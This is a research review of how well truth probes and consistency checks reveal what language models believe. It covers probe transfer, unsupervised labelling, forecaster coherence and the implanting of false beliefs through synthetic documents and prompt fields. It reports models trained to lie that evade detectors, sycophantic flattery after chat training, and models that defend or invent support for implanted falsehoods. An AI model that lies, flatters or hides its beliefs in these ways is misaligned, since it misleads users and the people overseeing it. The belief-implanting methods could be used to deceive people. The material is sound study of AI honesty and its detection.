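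The labels also mean that the joint probe can't be detecting literal truth across all of these datasets, because it learned to score accurate answers highly in six of them but false statements highly in the expectation-inverted one. What it detects is closer to compliance with what the situation calls for, one of the rival features von Klinski and colleagues used to cause errors in earlier probes. The joint probe also had labelled examples from every domain it was tested on, so its success doesn't show how well it would do on a new one.

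Ying and colleagues also found narrow directions. They located a general direction, removed it from the activations, and repeated this until little shared information was left. Probes trained on what remained still worked in their own domain but performed near chance in others. In a separate test, they erased information about one kind of truth, and the remaining probes then transferred to some domains but not others. They call the result a spectrum, which seems apt because the same model can contain directions that work in one domain, several or all of them.

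### Predicting transfer from geometry

Earlier researchers had compared probes by the ordinary cosine between their weights and often found truth directions for different tasks to be nearly at right angles. Ying and colleagues argue that this comparison is misleading because activations hardly vary along most of their dimensions. Their model's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but fewer than 100 account for most of the variation. They use a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives each dimension a weight according to how much the test data vary along it:

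similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For example, if two dimensions have variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), the ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, so the probes look like opposites. The weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or +0.98. The probes would rank nearly all the data the same way, because they differ only in how they weight a dimension that has almost no variance.

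This measure almost perfectly predicted how well a probe trained on one domain would do on another, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly to be expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores match those of an accurate probe will itself be accurate. The measure explains why ordinary cosines understated how much truth directions have in common. But it requires a probe trained on the test domain, and therefore labels there, so it can't forecast transfer to questions that nobody can answer.

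### Chat training and trained liars

Sycophantic lying was closer to the other domains before chat training. In the base versions of the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but the ethical one) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy. In the chat versions, the figures were 0.62 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models flatter users more. The two changes occur together, but the experiment doesn't show that one causes the other.

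Training a model to lie can cause a similar loss. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) fine-tuned 13 models to lie and used their written reasoning to verify what they believed. The paper's detectors that use activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models were prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe that transfers across every subject a researcher can label may still fail when a model starts to lie for a new reason, which is when people would most want to use it.

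### Do general directions drive the output?

A probe can detect a feature that the model never uses. To test whether a model uses truth directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's. Directions specific to one domain raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The domain-general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07.

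They conclude that general directions may be suitable for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. However, the effects are small, and the general direction came partly from sycophancy data, which had little to do with these questions. The sycophancy direction alone did even more harm.

Marks and Tegmark got much larger effects from a direction that generalized across topics. They computed the difference between a 13-billion-parameter model's average activations for true and false statements about cities, including negated statements. Adding this difference to the activations for false statements about Spanish words moved the model's verdict 85% of the way to its verdict for true ones. Subtracting it from the activations for true statements moved the verdict 97% of the way to false. But a direction that separated likely from unlikely text containing no factual claims also moved the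 verdicts, by 70% when added and 54% when subtracted, even though it classified truth poorly. So a direction can change which statements a model labels as true without being a truth direction.

### Perfect transfer from a shared template

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a probe to separate lies from honest answers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. All six transfers between subjects had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. But every lie came from a prompt that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma points out that a probe that only detected the fiction game would have got the same score.

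Nyoma later trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC was 0.873 within a family of models and 0.821 between families, so the fiction template can't fully explain the results. Prompt length might explain part of the rest. When he padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, probes still transferred between Qwen and another small model, SmolLM2, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost 0. Nyoma suspects that the padding itself confused Phi-3, but he hasn't settled the question.

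The surest way to keep a probe from using a template as a clue is to use the same template for true and false answers. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character prompt.

Another approach is to test how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on fragments of words and short phrases, with no access to a language model, and ran them on Marks and Tegmark's data. These classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate on the number comparisons, so a probe's success within those datasets is little evidence that it tracks truth. But the classifiers did not transfer to other datasets. After training on number comparisons,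 they were 49% accurate on Spanish translations, where the probes had reached 97%. After training on city statements and their negations, they were 50% accurate on negated translations, where the probes had reached 96% to 99%. The probes must have used something in the models beyond wording to transfer in these cases.

That contribution may still not represent truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what most people believe, and Bao and colleagues think truth probes probably capture the overlap between the two. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way such a feature could arise. They trained a very small model on text in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised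 individual facts and later developed a direction that separates true from false, because the accuracy of a text so far helps to predict how it continues. A direction learned this way could work across all subjects, but if the generally accurate texts in the training data repeated the same mistake, it would probably mark that mistake as true.

### Claims that bear on each other

Almost all of these studies compare unrelated statements. For example, a probe trained on cities transfers to Spanish vocabulary, but no fact about a city implies anything about what "nariz" means. Bao and colleagues did use sentences joined by "and", but they compared the probe's score for the whole sentence with the correct label, not with its scores for the two parts.

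A probe that transfers well can still give inconsistent scores to linked claims, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within a dataset. Suppose a probe gives true statements about geography and physics a score of 0.92 and false ones 0.85, while it gives true statements about cooking 0.30 and false ones 0.10. Its AUROC is 1 in all three subjects. But it fails the cross-domain check on the La Paz claims, because it gives each premise 0.92 and the conclusion 0.30, when the conclusion should get at least 0.84.

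*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing linked claims. One example asks whether New York has its shortest day in December or June. The premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, support "December" and count against "June". The researchers put such premises before the answer and recorded how a probe's reading of the answer changed. For a probe trained on Llama-2-7b without premises, the average reading was 0.50 when the answer stood alone. It rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones.

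This probe's readings respond to logical connections, but they also respond to irrelevant text. Unrelated premises shifted the readings about 90% as much as relevant premises did, and strings of random characters shifted them just as much as relevant premises. Training a probe with premises present reduced both effects to between 50% and 60% of the effect of relevant premises.

Schouten and colleagues also shifted the model's activations for the premises along the probe's direction, towards false. The probe's readings for conclusions that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, so the model seems to use this direction when it draws inferences.

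These experiments put the premises in the prompt, so they don't show that a model's standing beliefs agree across subjects. A model could accept "La Paz is higher than Lima" for the sake of argument and draw the right conclusion about pasta without believing either. In its later layers, a chat-trained version of OLMo tended more than the original to treat the prompt's assertions as true, even when they contradicted its own assessment. A cross-domain check should therefore present each claim in a separate prompt, with the same surrounding wording, and compare the readings.

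## Whether greater consistency goes with greater accuracy

Consistent beliefs can be false, but they might still be true more often than inconsistent ones. Several studies measure consistency alongside accuracy or a related property. The main ones examine a model's outputs: its answers, its stated probabilities or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Their results apply to probes only as far as a model's outputs reflect its latent beliefs.

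### Searching for labels that fit together

The most favourable evidence comes from internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM labels a set of claims true or false without using any correct labels. It looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other, by trying to maximise:

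U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and α is a weight. The sum is called mutual predictability. To compute it, the researchers put the other labelled claims in the prompt and record the probability the model gives to each label. I(D) counts contradictions under a simple rule, such as that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. Trying every possible labelling would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

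1. Give about eight claims random labels.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label the model finds more probable in light of the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent labels for the conflicting pair and keep the ones with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it with a probability that shrinks with the size of the loss and as the search goes on.
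5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to claims that already have labels.

Step 4 lets the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, the search at first keeps about 61% of changes that lower U by 5, but only 2% after 1,000 rounds.

The contradiction count has little weight in U. α starts at 50, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. Removing a contradiction therefore adds no more to U than raising the probability of a single label from 0.865 to 0.90. This helps explain why maximising U alone left many contradictions and the search needed step 3.

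Unlike CCS, ICM determines which group of claims is the true one. If a question has four proposed answers and one is right, reversing every label would mark the three wrong answers as true, which breaks the rule that conflicting answers cannot both be true. The model's understanding of the words "true" and "false" probably helps too. When the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

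### How good the labels were

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution right? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |
| Which chatbot response is better? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% |

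On the first three tasks, ICM came within about a point of the accuracy reached with correct labels. Human annotators were right only 60% of the time on the blog posts, so ICM recovered an ability they could not have taught. The Alpaca result is less relevant to truth because its test labels are majority votes of four people. The 68% therefore measures agreement with common opinion.

Logical consistency contributed less to these results than mutual predictability. Removing the contradiction rule lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. The rule was essential on Alpaca, but mainly because without it the search almost always gave every claim the same label. The researchers also created labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and models given these labels did substantially worse. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task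 better. If so, ICM recovers the model's view of a subject, including its mistakes.

ICM failed when the intended concept was not salient to the model. The researchers built poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. This failure is unsurprising, since no method could have inferred the preference without labels, but it has the same cause as the failures with planted features. The search finds a labelling that fits a concept salient to the model, which need not be the one the researchers want.

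A scaled-up version of ICM also supplied the training signal for a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Good human labels therefore still had an advantage in the subjects where answers are most clearly right or wrong.

### A theory of coherence optimization

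Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a prior, which is normally a pretrained model:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

In one example, a model assigns a 30% probability to a person using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to a person using mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair of answers, even though mustard is more probable than mayonnaise when burgers are considered alone, and ketchup is more probable than mayonnaise when fries are considered alone.

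This definition does not refer to truth. If a model assigns a probability of 50% to all three La Paz claims being false and 40% to all three being true, the all-false pattern is the most coherent set of answers.

The theory assumes that the order of the answers makes no difference to their joint probability. This holds for an ideal Bayesian reasoner but only roughly for language models. On that assumption, Qiu and colleagues prove a bound that applies when the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions are known. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible set of answers satisfies:

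|overall accuracy − accuracy on the N questions| ≤ √((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, a set of answers with χ = −20 has an overall accuracy within 15 percentage points of its accuracy on the known ones. For a less coherent set with χ = −100, the margin is 32 points. Accuracy on the known answers is therefore a better guide to overall accuracy when the set is more coherent, but the bound applies equally to accurate and inaccurate sets. Under the bound, a set with χ = −20 that is right on 10% of the known questions is right on at most 25% overall.

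Qiu and colleagues' main theorem shows that, in the worst case, a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available, but they also point out that maximising a lower bound does not make a method the best in practice. Moreover, pretraining fits a model to the text people write, which is a good guide to correct answers only where people mostly write the truth.

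Neither result covers a method that uses no labels. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence under a trained prior has the same effect as using labels, because the prior already reflects its training data, but they offer only a heuristic argument. ICM also maximises a slightly different quantity, mutual predictability, which scores each answer given all the others and not just the earlier ones. For example, suppose two claims are either both true, with probability 0.9, or both false, with probability 0.1. The coherence of "both true" is −0.15 and that of "both false" is −3.32. Mutual predictability is zero for both, because each answer is certain given the other, so it doesn't distinguish them.

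Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method could settle on a coherent but false conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model knows enough to make most such theories improbable, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the method's accuracy depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Their theory explains why answers that fit together under a well-informed model tend to be right, and it predicts that where the model is misinformed, the same procedure will find answers that fit its errors.

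In one of their small experiments, a Llama model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 mathematics problems in light of its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 46%, which suggests that accuracy often peaked and then fell, although picking the best of 40 noisy rounds also inflates that figure. In preliminary runs, the model occasionally collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, which the researchers suspect were highly coherent but inaccurate.

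### Forecasts and arbitrage

Forecasts allow a direct comparison, because researchers can check consistency immediately and accuracy once the events have happened. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4, the more capable model, was more consistent on every check, but by very different amounts. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions paired with their negations, GPT-3.5 had strong violations 53% of the time and GPT-4 11%. On a harder check based on Bayes' rule, the rates were 69% and 59%.

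They also found that improving consistency on one check need not improve it on others. When they told GPT-4 to work through each question together with its opposite, strong violations on the negation check fell from 11% to 3%. But strong violations rose from 13% to 17% on paraphrases and from 59% to 69% on Bayes' rule, although the Bayes' rule test had only 51 sets of questions.

A model that follows simple rules can be consistent without being accurate. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether suspects should get bail, then made the suspects' criminal records worse. The model switched from denying bail to granting it in only 5% of 1,560 cases. The researchers think the rate was low because the cases had so few details that the model could follow simple rules, and they note that such decisions need not be legally correct.

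Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency and accuracy together. They treat each forecast as a price and calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning from the forecaster. Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election and the Republicans 60% as well, and one of them is certain to win. The trader moves both prices to 50%. Under the researchers' market rules, moving the price of an event from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. If the Democrats win, the trader earns:

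ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041

The profit is the same if the Republicans win, and no other pair of prices guarantees a larger profit, so the inconsistency is 0.041. The measure penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite score 0.010, while forecasts of 89% and 1% score 0.057, although each pair's total is ten points away from 100%.

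The researchers applied ten consistency checks to forecasters built from eight language models, with and without written reasoning. They compared the results with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. The table gives some of the correlations across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to make larger errors.

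| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Inconsistency and error generally went together, but the relation varied greatly between checks. On the news questions, forecasters that did worse on negation, the rule behind CCS, tended to be slightly more accurate. The conditional check correlated most strongly with accuracy. This is encouraging for cross-domain checks, which also require a model to combine several claims, but the correlation is probably an overestimate because it is the highest of ten and comes from a small group of forecasters.

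General ability could produce much of the correlation between consistency and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. The correlations were 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below those for the ten checks combined. If ability correlated at 0.8 with both consistency and accuracy, and nothing else connected them, consistency and accuracy would still correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

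A better test is to make a forecaster more consistent and see whether its accuracy improves. Paleka and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini by replacing its forecasts with the trader's corrected prices. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. This doesn't contradict the accuracy argument for coherence, which guarantees only small gains. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, but its Brier score would be 0.25.

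### Beliefs, updates and bets

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across seven models, the relation between consistency and accuracy also depends on the kind of consistency. In one test, each model estimated a patient's chance of diabetes from some of the patient's measurements, then again after seeing the rest. Each model also estimated how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes. Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the first estimate to give what the second estimate should have been. The typical gap between this figure and the model's actual second estimate ranged from about 24 percentage points for a small Llama model to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

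Models that updated more consistently were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.96. General ability is unlikely to explain this, because the small Llama model diagnosed patients more accurately than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A simpler explanation is that a poor second estimate makes a model look both inconsistent and inaccurate. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate was less accurate than the first, despite the extra information. For the same six models, the estimate calculated by Bayes' rule was more accurate than the model's own second estimate. Enforcing consistency therefore helped these models, but they would also have been more accurate if they had kept their first estimate.

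A second test measured how often models bet on the side their own probabilities favoured, using open questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. No model did so more than 79% of the time. Consistency was only weakly related to calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. The correlations ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on how the researchers obtained the probabilities and what the model was told to maximise. The correlations between consistency and accuracy ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the betting results neither establish a relation nor rule one out.

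### Facts and their neighbours

Comparisons between models do not show which of a single model's answers to trust. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared questions within the same model. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changed its answer when other speakers in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis. Across 995 questions that the model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, misleading context reduced its accuracy to 34%.

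Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which answers would survive. For each of 2,000 facts they collected about eight related ones, such as prerequisites and implications, and calculated a score called neighbour-consistency belief:

S = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p(target) is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers the m related questions correctly. If it always gets the main question right and gets four related questions right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, the score is 0.36^(1/4), or 0.77. If it always gets even one of them wrong, the score is zero.

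The researchers tested four models on questions they had always answered correctly. Under pressure from other speakers, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% on the third or so of questions with the highest scores for knowledge of the surrounding facts, and by 23% to 29% on the third with the lowest. Knowledge of the surrounding facts therefore predicts differences in stability that repeating the question does not reveal. Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

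Despite its name, the score measures accuracy on the neighbouring facts, not agreement between them. Calculating it requires an answer key, and a model with perfectly coherent false beliefs would score zero. The stress test also started with answers that were already correct, so it could not show whether agreement with neighbours separates true answers from false ones. It measured which true answers the models kept, and they probably kept those because the training text covered the subjects well.

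Researchers can also increase stability directly. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 facts it didn't know and trained it to give the same answers whatever text came before the question. Its accuracy under pressure was 61%, compared with 33% for the better of two ordinary training methods. They warn that someone could use the same technique to entrench false information.

### From a correlation to a single belief

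Ability can raise both consistency and accuracy, since a model that knows the right answers will give answers that fit together. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of ability by writing multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, then tested whether a model's belief stayed the same as the conversation continued. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased their logical failures. Stronger models may therefore do better on ordinary consistency tests partly because they know more answers.

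Even if consistency and accuracy are perfectly correlated across models, passing a consistency check may not make a particular belief more likely to be true. Suppose three models are right about 60%, 75% and 90% of claims and pass 60%, 75% and 90% of consistency checks, but within each model, true and false beliefs pass equally often. Consistency then predicts accuracy perfectly across the three models, but if we know which model we are using, a passed check doesn't change the probability that the belief it tested is true.

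If we don't know which of the three models we are using, passed checks help identify it. If all three are equally likely, a claim the model accepts has a 75% chance of being true. One passed check raises this to 77%, and twenty independent passes raise it to just under 90%. More passes cannot raise it above 90%, because that is the accuracy of the best model.

To judge from a consistency check whether a single belief is true, we need to know how often the same model's true and false beliefs pass. Suppose 80% of a model's beliefs are true, and that 95% of its true beliefs and 70% of its false ones pass. A belief that passes then has an 84% chance of being true. On harder questions, where only half of the model's beliefs are true, the same pass rates give a 58% chance. If the errors on those questions are systematic, so that false beliefs also pass 95% of the time, the chance stays at 50%.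 Researchers can measure these pass rates only on questions whose answers they know. Applying the rates to questions nobody can answer requires assuming that the model's errors there are no more coherent than its errors on the known questions.

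## Models trained to hold coherent false beliefs

To find out how often a model's false beliefs pass a consistency check, researchers need beliefs they know are false. One way to get them is to implant a falsehood in the model. Researchers can then test whether the model changes its beliefs about other subjects to fit.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The main technique is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which gives a finished model further training on documents that treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, carried it out in three steps:

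1. They wrote a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, thought of specific ideas for each type, wrote the documents, and then criticised and revised them.
3. They trained the target model to predict the text of 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

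The documents describe a whole world because a claim alone leaves many of its consequences unspecified. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same. The universe context can specify such details in advance so that the documents don't contradict each other. It also gives reasons to accept the claim.

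Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims and graded them by how plausible they would be to a model. Two of the grades depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training data end.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 (they voted not to) |
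| After the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 (it fell) |

They compared SDF with two other methods, mostly on a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters. The first was prompting, for which they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective one. The second was mechanistic editing, which directly changes the weights that link a subject to a fact. For example, an edit might replace 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake.

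### From a cake recipe to a maintenance budget

One of the implanted claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, instead of the usual temperature of about 350°F. Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of task to test how far this error spread.

- *Downstream tasks* had a practical use for the claim. The model had to write code for a smart oven, or build a web page with a sample recipe.
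- *Causal implications* concerned a consequence of the claim without mentioning it, such as the safety rules about temperature that a commercial bakery needs.
- *Fermi estimates* were rough calculations several steps removed. A bakery's budget for maintaining equipment depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

The budget question is close to a cross-domain check because it spans baking, engineering and accounting. Another Claude model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers dropped any too ambiguous to classify.

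Both SDF and prompting produced models that used the implanted claims in all three kinds of task, though they used egregious ones less reliably. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. A model given the inverse-cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Another model had been given the claim that traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked how to redesign a finance degree, it recommended courses in psychology and neuroscience and cited invented brain scans in support.

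Much of the effect depended on the variety of the documents. When the researchers instead trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context, it repeated the claim about as readily when asked directly but applied it much less in indirect tasks. So a model's consistency across subjects partly reflects how many kinds of text about the claim its training data contained, which is not evidence of whether the claim is true.

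### Arguing with the models

BonJour thought that a system of beliefs that stays coherent under continuing input is probably true. Slocum and colleagues ran a test of this kind on implanted false beliefs. They told the models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. SDF models changed their answers only slightly, while prompted models often returned to the true answers.

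In another test, a Claude model argued against the implanted claim for four turns. It asked the Kansas model how such a narrow vote could have brought in a six-week abortion ban so quickly. The Kansas model replied that rural turnout had been unexpectedly high and that supporters had prepared their legal strategy in advance. The first point came from the universe context, but the model seems to have invented the second, so the objection led it to add supporting detail to the false story.

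Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues asked a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to look for contradictions in its knowledge and let it write up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

Outside evidence had more effect. SDF models gave up many of their false beliefs when a simulated web search returned the real account. But the original model also often accepted the false account when the search returned that instead. The models were responding to the apparent authority of the search result, so a search corrects errors only if its result is right.

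### What the probes read

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether truth probes would mark the implanted claims as true. They trained ordinary linear probes on 200 statements about which category a person, company or plant belongs to, then applied them to questions with one real and one implanted answer. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe marked the implanted answer as true and the real one as false.

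For both SDF and prompting, the probes read the false claim as true and the true one as false in most cases, except on the most egregious claims. A consistency check would not have caught the error, because the two readings were still consistent with each other. Prompted models also often dropped their claims under pressure, so a probe reading of "true" did not show that the model was committed to the claim.

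The researchers then tried to train probes that could tell implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They used synthetic documents to implant 20 false and 20 true claims in a model with 8 billion parameters, and also included 20 topics about which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on statements about the remaining one. The true implants kept the probes from succeeding just by recognising topics from the synthetic documents.

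These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but none of the claims about events after the cutoff and only two of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can distinguish the most plausible implants from genuine knowledge. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that a direction learned from other topics doesn't distinguish them. The result for events after the cutoff also calls for some caution, because the published list of false claims includes the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which really happened. The list may give the true version of that claim by mistake.

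Even where the probes succeeded, they may have detected something other than disbelief. When the researchers broke one probe's direction down into simpler features, some responded to false statements, some to hypothetical scenarios, and some to whatever is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have been detecting their style. The probe also needed labels for dozens of other implanted beliefs, which nobody would have for a model whose errors are unknown.

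### Where wider knowledge exposes the error

The egregious claims are the best evidence that coherence tracks truth to some extent. A model trained to believe an inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated the law, the model correctly identified the law as the mistake. When Slocum and colleagues showed models full descriptions of the false and real worlds and asked which was more likely, models with egregious implants usually chose the real one. Probes also distinguished these claims from genuine knowledge more easily.

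The likely reason is that egregious claims conflict with more of what the model already knows. Under an inverse-cube law, for example, planets could not keep stable orbits, so the claim conflicts with most of astronomy. A false result for a vote in Kansas conflicts with much less. The probability the original model assigned to each false answer also predicted how well the claim would take hold, with an R² of nearly 0.6 on most tests. The grades are only a rough guide, however, since Qwen defended the cake claim even though it counts as egregious.

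Fine-tuning changes a claim and some of its consequences together, so a consistency check between the cake temperature and bakery safety rules will probably pass. A check between the cake temperature and something the training documents never mentioned, such as how quickly sugar burns, is probably more useful because it is more likely to fail. Slocum and colleagues tried a version of this by confronting models with facts that contradicted their implanted beliefs. The models often kept both beliefs and said that the matter required "a nuanced understanding". Probing the two claims separately might reveal a conflict that such an answer hides, but the researchers didn't test this.

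### Documents that agree because they share a source

Slocum and colleagues started with poor training documents that contradicted the universe context, stated the claim vaguely and contained obvious placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then repaired one kind of flaw at a time. Making the documents more consistent, or their support for the claim more direct, substantially strengthened the implanted belief. Making them more realistic had much less effect. Whether the documents attributed the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference.

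Lewis warned that unreliable witnesses could make a false story look well supported by agreeing on it beforehand. The synthetic documents agree for a similar reason, since all 40,000 derive from one universe context. Their agreement is therefore no better evidence than a single document, but the model learned from them as if they were independent. Even a notice at the top of every document, saying that someone had written it to make language models believe something false, weakened only the egregious beliefs.

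Across several families of models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the larger models held the implanted beliefs at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

### False facts in the prompt

SDF requires a separate round of training for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept any claim placed in a marked field of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 false claims, with the relevant claim in that field before each document. They then tested the model on new claims.

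They measured how often the model acted on a claim from the prompt without citing the prompt. On simple questions, this "belief rate" was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. In one example, the prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. In its reasoning, the model presented this as something it remembered and calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023. A single false sentence in a prompt can therefore produce consistent answers even if the model didn't hold that belief beforehand.

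Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an activation pushes the model towards. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false claim. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as with true claims.

The result for the original model seems to conflict with the earlier finding that truth probes classify prompted falsehoods as true, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Slocum and colleagues used a larger model and the most persuasive of 20 prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger supplied one bare sentence. The two teams also used different measurement methods, and a linear probe could classify an activation as true even if that activation still pushes the model towards the word "false".

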